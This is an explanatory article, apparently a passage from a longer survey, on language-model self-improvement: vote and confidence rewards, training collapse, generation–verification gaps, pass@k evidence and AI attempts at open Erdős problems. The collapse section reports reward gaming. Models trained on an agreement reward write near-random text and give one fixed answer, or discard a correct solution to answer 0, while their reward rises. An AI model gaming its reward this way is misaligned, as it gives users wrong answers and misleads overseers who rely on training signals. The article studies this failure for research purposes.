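| Evenly split | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wrong answer favoured | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

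The vote amplifies whichever answer is already ahead, and more votes per round only speed this up. With five votes, a probability of 0.6 rises to 0.68 in one round, and 0.4 falls to 0.32.

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority. If a model is right in 30% of its attempts, the right answer will usually win a large vote when no wrong answer appears in more than 10% of them. It will usually lose when the same wrong answer appears in 35%. Voting therefore works well against careless slips, which vary from attempt to attempt, and badly against misconceptions.

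Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on six questions out of ten and 40% of the time on the other four, for an average accuracy of 52%. After many rounds, it always answers the first six correctly and never the other four, so its accuracy rises to 60%. If the proportions were reversed, accuracy would fall from 48% to 40%. Unless practice on one question helps with others, the loop can reach at most the accuracy that a vote over many sampled answers would have had at the start, though the student no longer needs the vote to reach it.

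*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that if reinforcement learning rewards a model for agreeing with its own most probable answer, the probability of that answer converges to 1, whether or not it is right.

Some methods reward the model's confidence instead of counting votes. One possible reward is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to its own answer. If this reward replaces Q in the softened operator from earlier, with η = 1, the operator squares every probability and rescales. Two answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 then move to 0.69 and 0.31, and after another round to 0.84 and 0.16. This sharpening is typical. When He and colleagues analysed voting and several measures of confidence in one framework, they found that all of them sharpen the model's initial distribution.

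### Early gains and later collapse

*TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, applies a majority-vote reward to the test questions themselves. The model doesn't see the correct answers, but it can practise on the questions before its final attempt. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used the same kind of reward on separate training problems, which makes it possible to test whether the improvement carries over to new problems.

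Their method works as follows.

1. The model writes 32 answers to each problem.
2. The most common final answer becomes the label.
3. Every answer that agrees with the label earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0.
4. A policy gradient step makes the rewarded answers more likely, and the procedure repeats.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on three sets of problems and tested it on three competitions. For comparison, they trained the same model with the correct answers. On two of the training sets, the MATH problems and old AIME competitions, voting matched the best results of training with correct answers. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training.

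On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, training with votes and training with correct answers also improved accuracy at a similar rate at first. With votes, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while with correct answers it kept rising. The peak was about 75% of the accuracy that correct answers eventually produced. The same collapse occurred on MATH after more than two passes through the problems.

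During the collapse, the model's reward rose sharply. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Because the reward measures only agreement, a fixed answer always earns 1, while honest attempts at a problem where they agree 40% of the time earn 0.4 on average. A small penalty on the KL divergence from the original model did not prevent the change.

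*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from science questions. After 846 steps of training with votes, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same with a question about a spinning wheel. All its attempts agreed on 0, so all received the full reward. The model could evidently still solve these problems, but training had taught it to ignore its own solution.

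This collapse occurs because the training objective favours a single answer, so drawing more samples would not help. It differs from the collapse that Shumailov and colleagues describe, in which models lost variety through repeated copying, with no reward involved.

He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with every self-assigned reward they tested. The timing of the collapse depended more on the model than on the engineering choices. A model whose confidence usually matches its correctness can train for longer before the reward becomes misleading. The researchers suggest using the step at which a model collapses as a quick test of how much it would gain from reinforcement learning with correct answers.

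Training on a small set of questions avoided collapse even when the initial vote was wrong on every question, and wrong votes could still improve the model's reasoning. This contradicts the simple arithmetic of voting, which treats each question separately, possibly because rewarding a popular wrong answer also rewards habits that help elsewhere, such as finishing the calculation and giving the answer in the expected form. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines when votes can replace a real check and describes the question as unsettled.

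The early gains from training with votes are not proof that the votes were informative. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* cites studies in which models improved with spurious rewards, or because they had already seen the test problems. Shafayat and colleagues used one model for all their experiments, so their results can't show how widely the method works.

Several teams have tried to prevent the collapse.

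- Shafayat and colleagues stop training at the peak, which they find with a small set of problems that have known answers.
- *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks, for each question, how large a share of the votes the leading answer has and how often the leader changes.
- *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a tool check the answers, which can overturn a popular wrong one.
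- *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how far the vote can be trusted when it rests on a limited number of attempts.

The first and third of these bring back an outside check. The other two use only the model's answers, so they can detect a close or unstable vote but not a misconception, because a wrong answer that gets 90% of the votes in every round can't be distinguished from a right answer that does the same.

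### The gap between judging and producing

It is hard to find the two prime factors of 8,633 without a calculator, but easy to check that 89 × 97 = 8,633. Many puzzles and programming tasks are also easier to check than to solve, so a model may be able to recognise a right answer that it rarely finds. Shafayat and colleagues call this difference the generation–verification gap, a term they take from Song and colleagues.

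For a model that filters its own answers, the gap can be measured as

accuracy of the answers it accepts − accuracy of all its answers.

Suppose the model is right with probability p, and accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. The accuracy of the accepted answers is then

p·a / ( p·a + (1 − p)·b ).

With p = 0.3, a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, 63% of the selected answers are right, a gap of 33 percentage points over the unfiltered answers. The judge is wrong one time in five, yet filtering more than doubles the share of right answers. If a equals b, the judge does no better than chance and the gap is zero. If b is larger than a, filtering makes the answers worse.

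For a vote, the gap is the majority's accuracy minus the accuracy p of a single answer. With three votes and two possible answers, the gap is about 5 points at p = 0.6, peaks at just under 10 points near p = 0.79, and is zero at p = 1. It is also zero at p = 0, because if a model always gives the same wrong answer, the vote returns that answer too and the model can learn nothing further from it.

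For some tasks, checking an answer is no easier than producing one. To judge whether a treaty was signed in 1648 or 1658, a model needs the same fact it would need to answer the question. It is unclear whether reasoning is one of these tasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) cites an influential finding by Huang and colleagues that language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes make it worse.

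A positive gap in the first round also doesn't guarantee lasting improvement. Suppose a model answers correctly 30% of the time, makes an obvious mistake 50% of the time and a subtle one 20%. As judge, it accepts 80% of the right answers and 10% of the obvious mistakes, but 90% of the subtle ones, perhaps because they look simpler. In each round, the student learns to reproduce the accepted answers exactly.

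| Rounds | Right answers | Subtle mistakes | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 20% | 47% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 76% |
| 2 | 53% | 45% | 84% |
| 5 | 45% | 55% | 85% |
| 10 | 32% | 68% | 87% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% | 89% |

Accuracy rises at first because the obvious mistakes disappear. It then falls because the judge slightly prefers some of the remaining mistakes to the right answers, and those mistakes replace the right answers. The judge's approval rises in every round, so someone who saw only the last column would think that training was still going well. If the judge accepted the right answers more often than any mistake, the same loop would converge to the right answer.

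Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove a related limit in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* for a program that estimates the coefficients of a linear relationship. In each round, a verifier accepts only data that roughly fit its beliefs, and the program trains on the accepted data. Filtering reduces the random error, so the first rounds can improve the estimate. In the long run, the estimate converges to the centre of the verifier's beliefs. A stricter verifier changes how quickly the estimate converges but not the value it converges to.

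Suppose the true value of a coefficient is 10, the verifier's estimates are centred on 10.5, and the program's estimate starts at 12. The program's error falls from 2 to 0.5 and stays there. If the program starts at 10.2 instead, its error rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The verifier's accuracy therefore limits how much the program can improve, and a program that is already more accurate than its verifier becomes less accurate by training on its verdicts.

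Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it on its own filtered images for 40 rounds. Its digits ended up sharp and looked comparable to those of a generator trained on all 60,000 images in the collection. Without the filter, its images degraded badly. However, the verifier that filtered the images was separate from the generator. In their account, a verifier is a person or a better model, so the filter adds knowledge that the generator lacks.

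When the model is its own judge, both roles share the same parameters, so training can change the judge too. The table does not account for this. If the judge learns to give high scores to whatever the student writes, the gap closes without any gain in accuracy. He and colleagues nevertheless report preliminary experiments in which models that checked their own answers improved steadily, without the collapse they saw with votes and confidence. They attribute this to checking being easier than solving in those tasks.

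### Self-made tasks and self-made judgements

A model can invent its own exercises without also deciding which answers are right. Descriptions of systems that learn "from zero data" often don't distinguish between the two. The difference matters because a wrong judgement teaches the model something false, while a badly chosen exercise just wastes some computing time.

| System | Who makes the tasks | What decides which answer is better |
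|---|---|---|
| Self-play in Go | the program | the rules of the game |
| Absolute Zero | the model | running code |
| R-Zero | the model | a vote among the model's answers |
| Training with votes (Shafayat and colleagues) | people | a vote among the model's answers |
| SPIN | people | human-written answers |

Zenil and colleagues make the same distinction, and they don't regard self-play in Go as a closed loop, because the program can't change what counts as a win.

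Absolute Zero (2025) applies this arrangement to language models. The model proposes its own tasks, and its answers are checked by running code. For example, a model might write a short program, choose an input and then try to predict the output without running it. The computer then runs the program and compares the actual output with the prediction. No person has to write the question or the answer, and the model's confidence in a prediction doesn't affect whether it is marked correct.

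Running code can check only answers that can be computed. A model that practises this way may get better at following programs step by step, but it may or may not get better at subjects such as history. The check also doesn't measure whether an exercise was worth doing. The output of a program that shuffles meaningless numbers can be as hard to predict as that of one that sorts a list. As with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained from "zero" still starts with what it learned in pretraining.

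R-Zero also has the model write its own tasks, but it judges answers by majority vote instead of by computer. One copy of the model, the proposer, writes problems, and another, the solver, answers each one several times and learns from its majority answer. According to He and colleagues, the proposer gets the highest reward when the solver's confidence is close to 50%, and a penalty for repetition keeps the problems varied.

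Aiming for 50% makes sense for learning, because problems that the solver always or never gets right produce no signal. But it also favours problems where the vote is less trustworthy. If only two answers are plausible, a 50% share makes the vote a coin toss. If the other half of the votes is scattered over many answers, the leading one is more likely to be right, but it may still be a common misconception. An ambiguous question can also split the votes evenly, and the proposer then gets the same reward as for a difficult one.

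Other systems change the proposer's reward. He and colleagues describe two of them. SQLM rewards problems that are neither too easy nor too hard, while in CPMobius (2026) a coach earns a reward for changes in its player's performance. The CPMobius reward is more directly tied to the goal of improving the player, since a confusing problem that teaches the player nothing should earn the coach nothing. But it depends on a trustworthy measure of performance. If the score measured only how well the player's answers agreed with each other, the coach could raise it by making those answers more uniform without making them more accurate.

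SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) resembles self-play only in that the model competes with its earlier self. In each round, the model writes answers to prompts that already have human answers, and training teaches the next version to prefer the human answers to the model's. SPIN may get more out of a fixed set of human demonstrations than copying them once would, but learning stops once the model's answers follow the same distribution as the human ones, because the comparison then favours neither.

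A model's predictions can also be judged against ordinary text. In methods that He and colleagues describe, the model reasons about the hidden next part of a text and is rewarded for predicting it correctly. This requires no labelled exercises, and the supply of text is enormous. The original text still provides reference answers, though nobody wrote it for that purpose.

In DuPO, the model tries to reconstruct its original input from its own output. For instance, it could translate an English sentence into French and then try to recover the English from the French. The original sentence is a target the model can't alter. But the check is incomplete, because a "translation" that just repeated the English sentence would pass.

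Chen and colleagues compare such signals across a survey of 1,250 papers on self-improvement from 2024 to 2026. They rank the signals from formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, down to a model's assessment of itself, and observe that demonstrated improvement follows the same order. They note that new systems increasingly add an outside signal instead of relying on self-criticism. The ranking is a judgement based on reading rather than a controlled comparison, and one person classified the papers. Part of the pattern may arise because improvement is easiest to demonstrate on tasks that already have a reliable check.

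## New competence, or more reliable use of what was there

An outside check keeps a model from learning its own mistakes, but it can only choose among answers that the model writes. Many researchers therefore suspect that training a language model against a check makes it more reliable without enabling it to do anything new. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Training makes the answers that the check accepted more likely and other answers less likely.
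2. An answer that the model never writes earns no reward, so training does nothing to make it more likely.
3. The trained model can therefore solve only problems that the original model would also have solved, given enough attempts.

The weak point is the word "nothing", because all of a network's answers depend on the same parameters. Rewarding one answer therefore also changes the probability of others, including answers to other problems, even if the model has never written those answers. The conclusion could still hold in practice if these side effects are small. Testing it requires measuring what a model can do in many attempts.

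### Pass@k

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. The two can move in opposite directions, as in this made-up case with two problems:

| | Success rate, first problem | Success rate, second problem | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 1% | 1.5% | 96% |
| After training | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

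In 256 attempts, the original model solves the first problem with probability 99.4% and the second with probability 92.4%. The trained model practically always solves the first and never solves the second. Training therefore makes the model twenty times as accurate when it gives a single answer, but worse for someone who can check 256 answers, because it no longer solves the second problem.

Drawing exactly k answers gives a noisy estimate. Researchers usually draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and calculate how likely a random selection of k answers is to include a correct one:

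1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If one answer out of four is correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

### Original models that overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare models before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checks. They tested several model families on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Both versions of a model got the same prompt without worked examples and wrote up to 1,024 answers to each problem in the hardest sets.

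The trained models were better at k = 1, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

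| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

These results come from GRPO, the group method. The researchers also tried five other algorithms, and three of them raised pass@256 very slightly on the new problems. On MATH500, an easier set, all six algorithms raised it very slightly. The evidence that training does not raise pass@256 much is therefore stronger than the evidence that it always lowers it.

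Lists of individual problems show a similar pattern. Out of 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, the original Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once, and a trained version solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. In one range of programming problems, the original version of another model solved 23 and the trained version solved 20, one of which the original had missed.

This is partly because trained models write less varied answers. When Yue and colleagues made a trained model's output as random as the original's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the original's.

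They also tested whether the trained model's reasoning was new by measuring the perplexity of its answers under the original model. The perplexity was low, which suggests that the original model would often write similar answers. This evidence is weaker because it comes from two problems, with 16 answers from each model, and because perplexity averages over all the tokens. One decisive token with a probability of one in a million would raise the perplexity of a 1,000-token answer by only about 1.4%.

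By contrast, a model trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, scored well above its original version at every k. An outside teacher can show the student solutions it would never write itself, which is not possible when filtering the student's own answers.

In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) counted the questions that a range of models started or stopped solving after training. Within the number of samples drawn, the models in total stopped solving more questions than they started solving. Some models became less predictable from token to token while their final answers became more uniform, so varied wording does not guarantee varied solutions.

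### Lucky guesses and the choice of k

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of finding the right answer within 1,024 attempts. A high pass@k may therefore partly reflect how widely a model guesses, which would favour the original models because their answers are more varied.

To address this objection, Yue and colleagues also looked at programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests, and found the same pattern. For the AIME, they removed problems that the model could guess without reasoning, which left 18, and read the solutions to the hardest ones. The original model had solved seven of these. The researchers could judge six of the seven, and five had at least one valid solution. The trained model had solved six, four of them with valid reasoning.

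Judging validity is not straightforward, though. One of the original model's solutions, printed as correct, is to a problem about the possessions of 900 residents. It gives 195 + 367 + 562 + 900 as 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 + 468 as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the answer, 73, is right. The method is sound, but a strict marker would not accept the calculation.

Any cutoff for k is also arbitrary. A language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write the solution to any problem that has one. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and restrict their claim to realistic numbers of samples. "What the model can already do" then depends on how many attempts someone can make and whether they have a check that finds the right answer among them. Someone without such a check can't use a right answer that appears once in 1,024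 attempts, so a large rise in pass@1 is valuable to them even if pass@1024 falls.

### Sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of how sharpening can improve a model without giving it new information. In the simplest version, the model scores each whole answer by the logarithm of its probability, and training favours the highest-scoring answers. This score is like the confidence reward in the previous section.

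A model may need training to write its own most likely answer, because choosing the most likely token at each step can miss it. Suppose a model's answers have two tokens. The first is A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. After A, two continuations are equally likely, and after B, the model writes the same continuation 90% of the time. Choosing the most likely token at each step gives an answer that starts with A and has a probability of 0.30, but the most likely answer starts with B and has a probability of 0.36. For long texts, finding the most likely answer can be intractable, although the model can easily calculate the probability of any given answer and so can be used to check which of two answers is more likely.

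Huang and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks. They drew 50 answers to each question and kept the most probable one. This often gave better results than choosing the most likely token at each step. Training some of the models to reproduce the selected answers in a single attempt also improved accuracy.

The number of samples this requires depends on the coverage coefficient,

C = average over prompts of 1 / π(y\*|x),

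where y\* is the model's likeliest answer to prompt x. If y\* has a probability of 10% for half of the prompts and 0.1% for the other half, C is (10 + 1,000)/2 = 505. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm that only samples answers and looks up their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to C. This turns part of the sceptics' argument into a theorem, since learning from samples becomes hopeless when the desired answer is rare enough.

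They also prove that an algorithm which deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid this problem if the answers are related, so that trying some provides information about others. The theory covers models that evaluate their own answers. An outside check adds information on every attempt and can favour a right answer to which the model gave a low probability, so training with such a check is not necessarily just sharpening.

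### Tasks on which the original model scores zero

Training a model on problems it never solves tests the sceptical view directly. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) does this with a family of puzzles called Manufactoria-HAS, using 742 for training and 100 for testing. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, had a pass@128 of zero. After reinforcement learning in several stages, it solved the whole family.

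A model with a 0.5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 128 attempts about half of the time, so a zero at k = 128 doesn't prove that success was impossible. But with 128 attempts at each, the model would probably solve about 47 of a hundred such problems, so a score of zero on a whole family implies much lower success rates. Going from there to 100% is hard to describe as making an existing ability more reliable.

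A model that has no complete solutions can start learning from partial credit. If the reward is the share of tests a program passes, one that passes three tests out of ten earns more than one that passes two, even though both fail. The sceptical argument depends on all failures earning the same reward.

Another way is to start with shorter tasks. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right half the time. It completes the task about once in a million attempts, so 128 attempts will almost certainly all fail. It completes a five-step task 3% of the time, so 16 attempts have a 40% chance of producing a success to learn from. If practice on short tasks raises the accuracy of each step to 90%, the model completes the 20-step task 12% of the time, and 128 attempts almost certainly include a success.

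Each step in this example only became more reliable, yet the model gained the ability to do the long task. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning works this way, making the model better at sub-tasks it can already solve until it can combine them into solutions it did not produce before. If so, the two sides may be describing the same change at different levels. However, the example assumes that skill at a step carries over from short tasks to long ones, and a model may fail to learn this transfer.

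### Longer training

Yue and colleagues trained for 450 steps, and they leave open whether much more training would change the result. The best-known attempt to find out is ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes prolonged training of a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 136,000 tasks from mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, which took about 16,000 GPU hours.

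Several features of the recipe preserve variety. The model samples its answers with more randomness than usual, and training allows larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens. A KL penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training replaced its reference copy on a fixed schedule, while NVIDIA replaces the copy when progress stalls or performance falls.

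Pass@1 rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 in logic puzzles. These figures alone don't show whether the model gained new competence, because pass@1 also rises when a model becomes more reliable at problems it could already solve. *RL Grokking Recipe* cites separate findings that ProRL extended what a model could solve on certain letter puzzles where the original model did poorly. The starting model had also learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers, so some of the patterns that further training strengthened came from another model.

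*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes how a team cancelled a long training run because of results from a shorter experiment. With 64 attempts per problem, the original model solved 20 of 30 problems, while the trained model solved 19 and none of the ten that the original had missed. The team concluded that more training would not help, though the cancelled run might have tested that claim better than the shorter experiment did. The team acknowledges that 30 problems are few and that it did not test ProRL's recipe.

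### Do the two sets of results conflict?

*Reachability Is Not Realization* (2026) gives the sceptical view some of its clearest support. It compares the answers a model normally gives with those that appear in 200 samples. In one pair of models with 32 billion parameters, training raised normal accuracy on 300 questions from 55.0% to 69.7%, a net gain of 44 questions. But the share of questions with a right answer among the samples fell from 96.0% to 82.7%, a loss of 40. In a second pair of smaller models, accuracy rose from 68.3% to 80.3%, while the share with a right answer among the samples barely changed, from 94.0% to 93.3%.

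The original models could already find a right answer to at least 94% of these questions, so training could add very little. The lack of improvement is therefore weak evidence about harder tasks, though the fall to 82.7% is a real loss. Yue and colleagues' competition problems are a better test because the original model failed on nearly a third of them even with 256 attempts, and training still did not raise the share it could solve by more than a fraction of a point.

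*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports controlled experiments in which reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement on the task and the practice problems were at the edge of the model's competence, neither too easy nor too hard. The paper offers this as a possible explanation for why researchers who test models on familiar kinds of mathematics find little gain, while those who use unfamiliar puzzles find a lot.

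Training before reinforcement learning may matter too. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on grade-school word problems. When the same model was first trained on worked solutions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. This earlier training can't fully explain the losses, because Yue and colleagues also found them in mathematics experiments that started from pretrained models without such a stage. However, those losses appeared at larger k, and 32 attempts may be too few to reveal them.

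Other researchers have looked for new abilities inside the network. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features, or patterns of activity, that had no measurable connection with reasoning early in training and a clear one by the end, and presents them as evidence that training builds new behaviour. But a habit that the original model used in one answer out of a thousand might also be undetectable at first and become visible as training made it common. Pass@k with very large k would be a useful addition because it can detect rare successes.

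### Why Go does not settle the question

AlphaGo Zero began with random weights and became far stronger, so a loop of practice can add competence. Yue and colleagues accept this, but give two reasons why language models may be different. There are vastly more possible texts than choices in a game, and a language model depends on pretraining to write anything sensible. Its samples therefore stay close to what pretraining taught it, and the few that stray further are usually nonsense and earn no reward.

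The difference depends more on how easily an untrained program gets a useful signal than on the number of possibilities. Go also has far more possible games than any program could play, but even two random networks playing each other produce wins to learn from. In self-play the opponent improves as well, so the program keeps winning about half of its games instead of nearly none.

The search can also try legal moves that the network would hardly ever choose, and value estimates provide feedback on them long before the game ends. Sampling whole solutions from a language model offers neither advantage. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and a problem has a single correct answer of five tokens, a random five-token answer is correct on average once in 10²⁵ attempts.

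The sceptical argument is therefore strongest for a model that writes a whole text and is judged only at the end. Yue and colleagues suggest that models which act in several steps and receive feedback along the way might learn more. *KARL* (2026) tests agents of this kind on searching for information. After three rounds of training, an agent's best score in two attempts exceeded the original model's best score in sixteen, and the agent solved some training questions that the original model had failed in all sixteen attempts.

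The improvement at every k measured is encouraging, but sixteen attempts are few. If the original model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, it has a 44% chance of failing all sixteen attempts, so it may already have been able to solve some of the questions that appear newly solved. A comparison with several hundred attempts would be more informative, but would take more compute, especially for agents that take many steps.

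### Open problems in mathematics

If a model solves a problem that no human has solved, it can't have copied the solution. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) introduced a test of 68 open conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or helped popularize. Models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none.

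Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that such a test is more informative than a company's announcement because companies report their successes but often not the number of failed attempts, the cost or the amount of human help. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that finding ten earlier solutions would have cost about $2,000 in tokens and that people then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that none of these ten results had been peer reviewed, and recalls that an OpenAI executive claimed in 2025 that ten Erdős problems had been solved. GPT-5 had found those solutions in the existing literature.

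Epoch AI made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, which brought Astra's total to five conjectures. One was Erdős's first problem in the collection, which dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. Powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, have this property, but 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work and have a smaller maximum. Erdős conjectured that the maximum of such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and Astra disproved this.

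| Problem | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 |

A further 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures all failed. Astra solved two of the problems every time, so not all of its successes were rare lucky samples. From a first reading, Adamczewski and Bloom think the six solutions to problem 74 use three different arguments, and the four solutions to problem 126 also use three.

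By 29 October, people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Every model Epoch AI had tested by then had a knowledge cutoff before the first of these solutions.

These results refute the claim that language models can only repeat what people have written. The sceptics make a different claim, that practice doesn't extend what a pretrained model could find by sampling. A pretrained model can also combine known ideas in ways that nobody has tried. Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions to open problems often come from such combinations, and that experts may need time to tell a new idea from a new arrangement of old ones.

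The test also does not show which part of Astra's training made the difference. Epoch AI observes that companies have disclosed little about how they obtained their most impressive mathematical results. Astra's success could come from more or better pretraining, human or synthetic solutions, reinforcement learning, more computation per problem, or a combination. Researchers would need the pretrained model and the versions from later stages of training to separate these causes, and would have to give each model the same open problems, tools and number of attempts.
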